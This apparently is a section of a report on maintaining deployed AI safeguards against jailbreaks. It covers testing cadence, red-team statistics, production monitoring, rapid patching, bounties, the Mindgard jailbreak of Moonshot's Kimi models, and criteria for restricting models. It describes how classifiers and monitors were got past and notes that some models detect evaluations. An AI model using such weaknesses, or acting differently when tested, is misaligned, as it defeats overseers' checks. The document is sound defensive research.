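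A narrow jailbreak can also be enough to push risk above tolerance. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, can justify a response even if the technique that produced it is unreliable. Governments may act before a jailbreak is fixed. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak, whose severity remained contested.

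For the fastest harms, L is effectively zero, because risk jumps to R0 as soon as the safeguards fail and attackers know about it. Annualised risk then exceeds the tolerance during every failure if R0 is above T. Even under the more lenient test of expected harm over a year, the developer can afford few failures. If safeguards are broken for a share b of the year and leave a risk of Rs when they work, average risk is

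(1 − b) × Rs + b × R0.

If Rs is 0.2T and R0 is 10T, average risk stays within T only if the safeguards are broken for no more than about 30 days a year. Jailbreaks that worked one day in ten would raise average risk to 1.18T, and one day in five would raise it to 2.16T. If R0 is 100T instead, the limit drops to about three days a year.

Those limits are optimistic, because attackers who wait for a working jailbreak will make more attempts on the days when one is available. A developer whose model can cause such harm therefore can't justify a release by promising quick repairs. It has to either keep R0 low, for instance by limiting the dangerous features to people it has vetted, or show that its safeguards will almost never fail.

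## How often to re-measure, and with what tests

For slower harms, a developer can rely on repairing a safeguard after it fails, if it notices the failure early enough. How early it notices depends mainly on how often it tests.

### The cadence rule

In the worst case, a safeguard fails the day after a test, and the developer doesn't find out until the next one. It then has to confirm that the failure is real, and either repair the safeguard or restrict the model. To keep risk within the tolerance, all of this has to fit into the response window L:

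re-measurement interval + time to confirm + time to repair or restrict ≤ L

In the earlier example, annualised risk rises from 0.2T to 3T over 180 days, and L is 51 days. If confirmation and repair take 14 days, the developer can leave at most 37 days between tests.

Quarterly testing would be too slow. With 91 days between tests, a failure could go uncorrected for 91 + 14 = 105 days, by which time risk would have reached about 1.8T. Few failures would last that long, but if a failure is equally likely on any day, there is a 59% chance that it happens more than 37 days before the next test and so outlasts the window.

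The table applies the rule to several of the windows calculated earlier.

| Difference from the example | L | Longest interval if confirmation and repair take 14 days | Longest interval if they take 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 days | 37 days | 44 days |
| Risk is already 0.5T at failure | 36 days | 22 days | 29 days |
| The jailbreak doubles the number of attempts | 25 days | 11 days | 18 days |
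| Risk rises over 60 days instead of 180 | 17 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| Risk rises to 10T instead of 3T | 15 days | 1 day | 8 days |

Saving a week on repairs makes little difference when L is 51 days, but when L is 15 days, it lets the developer test about once a week instead of every day.

The rule assumes tests give immediate results, but expert red-teaming doesn't. Suppose a developer runs month-long exercises back to back and receives a report only at the end of each one. If a safeguard fails just after the testers have tried the affected requests, nearly two months could pass before the developer learns of it. Testers should therefore report each successful attack the same day.

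The rule also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a test has only an 80% chance of detecting one, the developer may want to fit two tests within the window. Two intervals plus 14 days must then fit into 51 days, so the interval falls to 18 days. The chance of detection rises to 96% if the second test doesn't miss the failure for the same reason as the first.

### Scheduled, triggered and continuous tests

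Practitioners haven't agreed on how to decide when to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists as open questions how often to test and whether time or events should determine this. The research organisation METR (2025) found that company policies generally specify when and how often to run evaluations, including after deployment. For a control target, a developer needs both a schedule and a list of events that trigger a test, because each catches failures that the other misses.

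Scheduled tests run whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so they can catch failures with no obvious cause. They also give the developer regular results to compare. But they don't show what happens between tests.

Event-triggered tests shorten that delay when the cause is visible. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions changes by the developer, such as opening a fine-tuning service, and outside developments, such as new agent frameworks or new ways to get around safeguards. Each of the following events should trigger a test.

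| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, even under the old name | Capabilities and all safeguards, with full red-teaming |
| Retrained or loosened classifier | Stored attacks, plus new ones aimed at that classifier |
| New tool, platform, fine-tuning option or user tier | The new configuration with all its layers running |
| Jailbreak reported or posted, including one for another company's model | The technique and its variants, on every version still in use |
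| New agent framework or elicitation method | Capabilities, then the safeguards if the control target has risen |
| Unexplained change in the number of blocked requests, flags or bans | Stored attacks on the live system, then new attacks |

The developer can test its own changes before releasing them, so a failure the test catches never reaches customers. With outside events, the response window may already have started by the time the developer runs the test. Triggered tests also miss any failure that comes without a visible event, such as a jailbreak that a few people share privately.

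Clymer and colleagues think continuous testing is generally the right approach. A developer that tests only periodically has to estimate current risk by extrapolating from the last result, and they consider this difficult enough to require more cautious estimates. In their example, the red team keeps working for months after launch, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks with a budget similar to a novice attacker's. The developer also buys black-market jailbreaks at prices a novice might pay.

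A red team that works every day can still take weeks to find a particular weakness. If the team needs m days on average to find a jailbreak the public has already found, or one like it, and the rate of discovery is constant, its chance of finding one within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m). For a 95% chance within the 37 days allowed in the example, m has to be about 12 days. If m is 37 days, the chance is only 63%.

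Bounties bring in more people and cost little when nobody succeeds. But a month without submissions could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the reward is too small to attract anyone. The developer can't tell which unless it knows roughly how many hours participants spent trying.

Bounties also miss people who can't or won't join them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and have their findings graded by criteria they can't see. According to the article, a researcher outside these programmes has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to a developer. Developers may therefore never learn of some working jailbreaks that people would have been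 willing to report.

A sensible arrangement would combine these methods, with the less expensive ones run more often. The developer can run a few hundred stored attacks automatically every day, which would quickly show if an update had accidentally disconnected a classifier. It can use a standing red team and a bounty to look for new attacks. It would also run a full test with fresh testers at least as often as the cadence rule requires.

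### AISI's plan for regular assessment

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats later tests as part of the case for releasing a model. It recommends five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet. It should also describe the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
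2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful behavior out of the model. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming of single layers or the whole system, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outside organisations should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
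4. **Plan regular assessments.** The developer tests the safeguards again after launch and improves its methods as better ones become available.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer uses both to justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them.

Under the fifth step, even an excellent launch test isn't enough without a credible plan for repeating it. The AI Security Institute also sees value in having outsiders criticise the justification and in publishing a redacted version. Outsiders could then object to a weak plan before the model goes on sale.

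If maintenance is a safeguard, then red teams, bounties and patching processes all seem to count as safeguards. A developer that cuts its red-team budget has then weakened a safeguard, even if the model and its classifiers stay the same, and should review whether it can still justify the deployment.

The summary of the principles calls for regular assessment but doesn't specify an interval, which the cadence rule can supply. In the running example, the plan could commit the developer to a full test at least every 37 days and an extra test after any listed event. It should also state which result counts as a failure, and who has the authority to restrict the model if the 14 days for confirmation and repair run out. Without these details, a developer could test regularly and still respond too late.

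### How many attempts a KCI needs

Larger tests can detect smaller declines. The rule of three, applied earlier to hours of red-teaming, also works for numbers of attempts. If safeguards block all of 300 independent attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the block rate had fallen to 97%, the same test would produce about nine failures on average, and only about one run in 9,000 would produce none.

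Requiring a perfect score causes many false alarms, though. Suppose the control target allows a failure rate of 1%, and the safeguards' actual rate is 0.5%. In a test of 300 attacks, they would still let at least one through 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few failures and support the same conclusion. If it allows up to three, the developer needs about 775 attacks to show that the rate is below 1%, and these safeguards would pass 46% of the time instead of 22%.

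Comparing two tests requires similar caution. If three of 300 attacks succeeded last time and nine succeed this time, the failure rate seems to have tripled. But if the true rate hadn't changed, at least nine of the 12 successes would still fall in the second test about 7% of the time. A developer that tests every 37 days runs about ten tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 40%. The developer should therefore follow a worrying result with a larger test straight away, which is one reason to allow time for confirmation.

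All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts that use the same technique aren't. A set of 300 attacks might consist of ten techniques, each applied to 30 harmful requests. If the safeguards detect a technique, they will probably block most of its 30 attempts, and if they don't, most may succeed. So after the first few attempts with each technique, the rest add little information.

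Statisticians adjust for this by estimating an effective number of independent attempts. With n attempts in total and k for each technique, it is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The correlation ρ measures how closely the results of attacks that use the same technique agree. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the attacks always succeed or fail together. The table shows roughly what a developer can conclude if all 300 attacks fail.

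| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A developer can easily create thousands of test prompts by combining a few techniques with many requests, but this does little to narrow the bound. The developer would learn more from trying 300 techniques once each, although these are much harder to collect. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

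Clymer and colleagues suggest that when testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several edited versions of each one and give them to different testers, who continue from there. This gives a steadier estimate of how much the patching process slows attackers down. But all the versions come from one discovery, so they provide almost no evidence about how often people will find new jailbreaks.

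### How the measurement itself decays

Even a large, varied test becomes less informative as the developer patches its safeguards against the attacks in it. Suppose the safeguards block every attack they have been patched against and 90% of new ones. If four-fifths of the attacks in a test have already been patched against, the safeguards will block 98% of all the attacks in that test.

In their example, Clymer and colleagues forbid the developer to train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the patching process that it also uses after launch. This limits overfitting, but the attacks used for patches still lose their value as tests. The developer therefore needs held-out attacks that the people who build the safeguards haven't seen. An outside organisation could keep them so that nobody trains on them by accident. Once the developer has used a held-out attack to make a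 repair, that attack should be grouped with the old ones. Ten tests a year with 300 attacks each would require up to 3,000 new attacks, so the developer may have to reserve held-out attacks for its most important tests.

The testers change too. They may get bored and stop looking for new attacks, or hold back because they own shares in the company. Clymer and colleagues recommend that contractors receive bonuses for success and have no financial interest in the release. They also recommend removing contractors who do much worse than the others. Removing them could keep the team motivated, but it also raises the average skill of those who remain. Later teams may then break the safeguards faster even if the safeguards haven't changed.

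Experience can have the same effect. In continuous testing, red team members eventually get requests that they have already had answered, so they know what a correct answer contains. They can then recognise when the model is wrong and push it towards the right answer, which a real novice couldn't do. Clymer and colleagues discuss three ways to handle this:

- Testers don't know the answer and lose points for submitting a wrong one. This is the most realistic arrangement, but only as long as they really don't know.
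- Testers don't know the answer but can submit attempts without a penalty, for instance once every five minutes. This makes the task easier than a real attack and still fails if they remember the answer.
- All testers receive the answer in advance. This is the least realistic option, but it removes the difference between new and experienced testers. The developer then has to stop them from pasting the answer into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

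Sharing the answers makes sense when the developer mainly wants to compare results over time. Fresh testers who don't know the answers would be better for estimating what novices could achieve.

A safeguard can seem harder to evade as testers get bored and easier as they gain experience, so a steady result could hide both effects. One way to check is to keep a copy of the system from an earlier test and have the current team attack it. If they break it in half the time the earlier testers needed, at least part of any recent decline in the effort needed to evade the safeguard probably comes from the testers.

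Graders can also change. A developer that uses an AI model to judge whether answers are harmful may replace that model or edit its instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' fine-tuning results, described earlier, showed that changing the grader alone can change the conclusion. To detect such changes, the developer can keep a fixed set of a few hundred answers graded by experts and have the current grader mark them at every test. If the grader used to mark 2% of these answers as harmful and now marks 4%, the harmful share in the new test may double even if the safeguards haven't weakened.

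Each test should use the same reference set but new held-out attacks. A good result on the reference set shows only that the developer is still measuring the same way.

Finally, the tested system can come to differ from the one customers use. A developer may update the product but not the test environment, or test with a stricter classifier setting than customers get. It can limit these differences by testing through ordinary customer accounts and recording the exact version of every layer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the only intended difference is the speed of patching. The deployed system updates every 24 hours, but the tested one also updates whenever a tester has had three requests answered. Experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. Without these extra updates, a tester with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer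 before the next daily update. This adjustment, like the fixed request rate in their uplift model, would understate the risk from an attacker who can use many answers at once.

The model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected evaluations. Testing in the live product with realistic conversations makes detection less likely but can't rule it out.

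### What production monitoring can and cannot show

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because it covers the deployed system and its customers. It can show that many accounts have started to paste the same text, or that customers use a new tool in a way no tester considered. If the monitor recognises a jailbreak posted online, it can also show within hours that people are using it.

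Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants in total, to identify problems in monitoring deployed AI. They did not test solutions. Several of the problems limit what a developer can learn about its safeguards.

The most serious problem is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable labels showing which conversations were harmful. Such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. If a jailbreak gets past both the classifiers and the monitor, nobody flags the conversation, so it doesn't appear in the count of jailbroken interactions. Reviewing random conversations helps little when misuse is rare. If one in 100,000 conversations contains a successful jailbreak, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

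A developer can estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting attacks. Red team members use jailbreaks through ordinary accounts without warning the people who review flagged conversations. Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted jailbreaks, or 30%, and find 60 real ones in the same month. The total number of real jailbreaks would then be about 200, though with only 40 planted attacks, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 350. Real attackers may also hide better than the red team, in which case even that range would be too low.

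Monitoring often can't establish why a user is making a request. For example, Anthropic's Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across conversations, can't determine this definitively. A security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw. So even if a classifier applies its rules correctly, the number of conversations it flags doesn't show how much harm the model is contributing to.

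The evidence may also be scattered. An agent can work across several services, each with its own logs, and the application's maker or a cloud provider may hold records that the model's developer never sees. Privacy law or promises to business customers can prevent these companies from sharing them. More detailed logs would help reconstruct an attack but also expose more about ordinary users.

Some workshop participants worried about how organisations interpret the data they have. One called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". A developer that reports 60 jailbroken interactions without a range or an estimated detection rate implies that it knows the total.

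Trends in monitoring data can also be misleading. The number of detected jailbreaks may fall because attackers have given up, or because they have found a technique that the monitor doesn't recognise. To find out which, the developer has to run its own attacks on the system. Monitoring is therefore a good way to trigger a test, but a month with few detections doesn't justify postponing the next scheduled one.

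Another workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring finds an anomaly. In the running example, if a warning goes unread for two weeks, the developer has used up the time it set aside to confirm and fix the problem.

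## Patching safeguards quickly

To fix a jailbreak, the developer detects it, reproduces it, generates variants, updates a classifier or the model, tests the update for missed attacks and false alarms, deploys the update, and measures the safeguards again. In the running example, the developer has 14 days to complete the steps after detection. Computers can do some of the work in hours, so most of the delay probably comes from steps that need people.

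### Where the loop loses time

A jailbreak can go undetected indefinitely. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty. A classifier can flag only what it recognises, so the developer learns of other jailbreaks when somebody tells it about them or its own testers find them.

To reproduce a jailbreak, the developer tries it on the current version of the product. This is slow if the report contains only screenshots or if the attack is unreliable. If the attack works one time in ten, the developer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The developer also has to find out which layer failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers that was caused by a software error. The error let users receive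 up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed it.

A language model can quickly write hundreds of variants of one attack. Some won't work, and if the developer trains a classifier on the variants without checking them, the classifier may learn to block harmless text.

How long an update takes depends on what the developer changes. The developer can adjust a classifier's threshold almost immediately, but a stricter threshold also blocks more legitimate requests. Probes are relatively quick to retrain, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Fine-tuning a full classifier generally takes longer. Retraining the main model is slower still, and it can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, which then need testing.

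Testing for false alarms requires a lot of data. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five refusals, too few to show whether an update has raised the rate by half. A sample of 200,000 would contain about 100 refusals before such an increase and 150 after it. A shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real conversations without blocking them, can provide a sample that large. Anthropic ran one for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. That is more than twice the 14 days available in the example, but a popular service could collect 200,000 requests much faster.

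The update then has to reach every model version, cloud platform and customer-tuned model that needs it. Finally, testers attack the patched system with methods the developer didn't use to build the patch. This testing can take days of expert work, so it usually makes sense to deploy a promising patch first and finish testing afterwards. Until the developer has the results, it shouldn't count the safeguard as repaired.

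### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed organizing defense around this loop. Attackers had publicly broken many new defenses within hours of their release, so the paper suggested that developers learn to notice new jailbreaks and quickly block whole families of them, rather than try to build a defense that nobody could break.

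Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six families of attacks. They gave each defense a few successful examples from every family, or only one in the hardest trials. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per family, spread across different harmful requests, and the defenses used these together with ordinary requests. The researchers measured how often new attacks from each family still succeeded. They also tested modified versions that the defenses hadn't been given, to represent attackers who adapt after a patch. They averaged the results over GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a separate classifier screening the requests.

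| Defense | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the screening classifier | Best on both seen attacks and unseen variants, with very few extra refusals |
| Regex | Uses text-matching rules written by a language model | Cut success on seen attacks more than 15-fold, but did much worse on unseen variants |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Also lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
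| Guard few-shot | Shows the screening classifier the five most similar known attacks with each request | Lost less on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defense prompt | Adds protective text to each request | Sometimes did better on unseen variants than on seen attacks |

With one example per family, guard fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 99.6% on seen attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 12% without imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 per family. Using the strongest model to write the imitations, instead of the weakest, lowered the success rate by about 40%.

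A 93.6% reduction means attackers need about 16 times as many attempts per success. That is a large improvement from observing just one example, but real attackers may do better than the test suggests. Peng and colleagues chose their unseen variants in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past the patched system. They also acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

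Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak by reviewing the model's answers. Their results are good evidence that updates can be fast and general, but they don't show that a developer would notice the attack.

### What deployed classifiers achieve and cost

Patching works better if the classifier is already hard to break. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen both requests and replies. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed, and a language model turns it into training examples. To cover a new kind of misuse, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

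Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version blocked over 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. So the best human red-teaming result and the acceptable refusal rate come from different systems.

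A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two types of attack that got past the older design. One weakness was that the output classifier judged replies without seeing the requests, so it could miss harmful replies that look harmless on their own. More training examples wouldn't have let it see the requests, so Anthropic built an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request.

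This took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. In the table, a flaw is serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

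| System | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the older design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

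The clearest gain is the lower computing cost, which makes it affordable to screen all traffic and leaves money for extra classifiers when a new threat appears. The final version refuses one request in 2,000, a slightly higher rate than either of the two previous versions.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the final version's rate is based on a single flaw. If that version were no more robust than the older design, there would still be about a 15% chance that its test found at most one of the 14 flaws found in the two systems. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

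A bounty also may not attract the best attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak and a single serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

### Bounties and outside reports

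Outsiders may know of many more jailbreaks than the developer does. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who both look for jailbreaks professionally, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that research by one of them found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. If these were all unrelated, a developer that fixed one a day might need months. But if they combine the same few techniques, blocking one technique could disable many jailbreaks at once.

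The confidentiality agreements attached to OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks can delay patches at other companies. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported it to one company to warn the others. Anthropic has better terms for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, so people who could sell a jailbreak have less reason to report it.

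According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team instead. Barton-Cooper emailed the team in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Google argues that bounties are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support their view that a first patch can be fast. Google's argument is stronger for flaws like the one that made Anthropic redesign its classifiers. But a slow fix is a poor reason to reject reports, because a developer that knows about a serious flaw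 can restrict the affected feature while it works on a repair.

Companies may have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered, because a record that a company knew of a flaw could later help people who sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse, similar to one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Companies would have a limited time to fix flaws before researchers could publish.

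The clearinghouse would also publish how long repairs take for each model, which would be especially useful because most claims about patching speed come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, estimates that many classifier changes take one to ten days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would benefit from better reporting terms, but outsiders could use the published repair times to check their claims as well as the companies'.

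### The report to Moonshot

The case of the Chinese company Moonshot AI shows how long a report can remain unresolved. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, says that in July 2026 it jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later.

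The news was public by 30 September, when bdnews24 ran *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Ghosh's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Moonshot told the BBC it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. According to *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, on the Israeli news site ynet, Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised the decision to publish them. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Moonshot had known since 27 July and that Mindgard had withheld key details of the method.

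Sixty-five days passed between the first email and 30 September, whereas the developer in the running example has 14 days to confirm and repair a flaw after detecting it. The dates come from Mindgard, and outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot investigated slowly or overlooked the emails. The severity is also unclear because, as Ghosh notes, the researchers did not establish whether the models' advice would work.

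Even a quick repair might have had limited effect, because Kimi is an open-weight model and a patch doesn't reach downloaded copies. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, says K3 was released on 16 July and its weights were due by 27 July, the day of Mindgard's first email.

### Whether patches delay attackers enough

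There is good evidence that patching blocks individual jailbreaks but leaves the type of attack working. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that training models against known attacks can become a cycle in which attackers keep finding new ones.

Patches can also gradually raise the refusal rate. If each one adds 0.01 percentage points, 50 patches in a year would increase the rate from 0.05% to 0.55%. Customers would then see 11 times as many refusals, and the developer would be under pressure to loosen the classifier.

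Defenders of patching can reply that it doesn't need to eliminate a type of attack to be useful. If attackers need the model for weeks and must keep finding new jailbreaks, many may give up. Whether enough of them do depends on how long each jailbreak lasts and how long it takes to find another.

The 100-request project from earlier shows how much these two times matter. The attacker makes five requests a day and takes seven hours to find the first jailbreak. The attacker needs 19 replacements if the developer patches each jailbreak after one day of use, but only two if each lasts a week. The table assumes eight-hour working days and, as before, that nobody succeeds without the model's help and that attackers persist for another 30 days on average after the first two weeks.

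| Time to find each replacement | Harm removed if a jailbreak lasts one day | Harm removed if it lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 4% |
| 7 hours | 44% | 8% |
| 30 hours | 91% | 24% |

Without patches, the seven hours attackers initially spend searching for a jailbreak would prevent about 3% of the harm. Daily patching adds almost nothing if attackers can find a replacement jailbreak in ten minutes. If finding a replacement takes 30 hours, daily patching prevents enough harm to meet a 90% control target, but only if the developer also detects each jailbreak within the day. Faster patching and harder-to-break classifiers therefore depend on each other.

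A developer could use Clymer and colleagues' method for testing patches to measure how long testers need to get past each new patch. They update the tested system every 24 hours or after three successful requests, and start extra trials from edited copies of a known jailbreak. The 30 hours in Anthropic's test was the time to a first discovery, and finding a replacement may take much less time because the attacker already knows what used to work.

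Sharing strengthens the objection, because ten minutes is realistic for people who copy a replacement someone else has posted. They still have to wait between a patch and the next post, and the table leaves out that wait. It could be long if the patch blocks a whole family of attacks, but very short if changing a few words gets past the patch.

Patches may also force attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of capability for two attacks on the older classifiers, using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But a developer can't count on such losses, since the strongest jailbreak in Anthropic's later tests caused almost none.

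Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. They expect it to work better if misuse requires a long series of exchanges, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, which gives the developer some warning. For slow harms, the case for patching is convincing if the developer usually detects jailbreaks within about a day and its testers need many hours to find a new one after each patch. If the testers need only an hour, daily patches remove about a tenth of the harm, and the developer has to redesign the safeguard or restrict the model.

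## When to restrict or withdraw a deployed model

A developer can restrict a model without shutting it down. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine: blocking or approving particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They adapted their framework from incident response in cybersecurity. The framework applies only when the developer still controls access to the model, so it doesn't cover models whose weights have been published.

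### From a wider margin to full withdrawal

The table lists the main options, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | What it does | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider classifier margin | Blocks more requests that resemble dangerous ones | More false alarms | The classifier may still miss the attack |
| Removed features | Turns off tools, long agent runs or fine-tuning, for example | Breaks products that need them | Doesn't help if a plain answer is enough to cause harm |
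| Verified users only | Keeps access for customers on an approved list | Most harmless users lose access | Attackers may break into approved accounts |
| Replacement by a weaker model | Sends some or all requests to an older model | Worse answers | The older model may have the same flaw |
| Full withdrawal | Ends all access | Defenders lose the model too | Attackers keep the answers they already have |

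A classifier's margin is the set of probably harmless requests that it blocks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger margin than it had given any earlier model, so that a minor jailbreak would get answers only to requests within the margin, where answers are unlikely to do harm. The developer can widen the margin further when it learns of an attack and narrow it after a fix.

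Limits on the number of requests are harder to place in the table because their value depends on the attack. An hourly cap would slow an agent that makes thousands of attempts, but it would not affect the attacker in the 100-request example, who needs only five answers a day.

O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine these options. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps the model available to a short list of customers whose work affects public safety and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has a fix. In another example, attackers have a tool that is good at hacking. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because it decides that attackers could take over their accounts. A list of verified users may therefore be a weak safeguard against cyber attackers.

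Most of these options need preparation. Checking customers' identities takes time, and so does testing whether their products still work with an older model. O'Brien and colleagues want customers in critical fields to have a fallback ready, which could be another AI model, ordinary software or human operators. They also want contracts to permit emergency restrictions and exclude those restrictions from uptime guarantees. Otherwise, a developer could face legal pressure to bring back a dangerous model early.

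Withdrawing a model tends to become more disruptive the longer it has been deployed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once other products rely on it.

### What a trigger has to specify

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Outsiders can check such a promise more easily if the developer writes down what will trigger the correction.

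In the 100-request project, for example, with an average persistence of 30 days, removing 90% of the harm took a total delay of 69 working days, or about 5.5 hours per request.

| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Average time testers need to get a harmful request answered |
| Level | Less than 5.5 hours |
| Confirmation | A second team gets a similar result within three days |
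| Who decides | The head of safeguards or a named deputy, with no veto for the product team |
| Deadline | 14 days after the first result, by which time a repair must have passed a new test |
| Default if the deadline passes | Only verified users keep the affected features |
| Evidence needed to restore access | Testers who had no part in the repair need at least seven hours per request |

The gap between 5.5 and seven hours keeps small measurement errors from switching access off and on repeatedly.

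Confirming bad results with a second test prevents many needless restrictions. In the earlier example of ten tests a year, a developer that restricted its model after every bad result would have a 40% chance of doing so needlessly at least once. If it acted only when a second, independent test with the same 5% error rate also gave a bad result, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe ones. The developer could therefore widen the classifier's margin after the first bad result and wait for the second before doing anything harsher.

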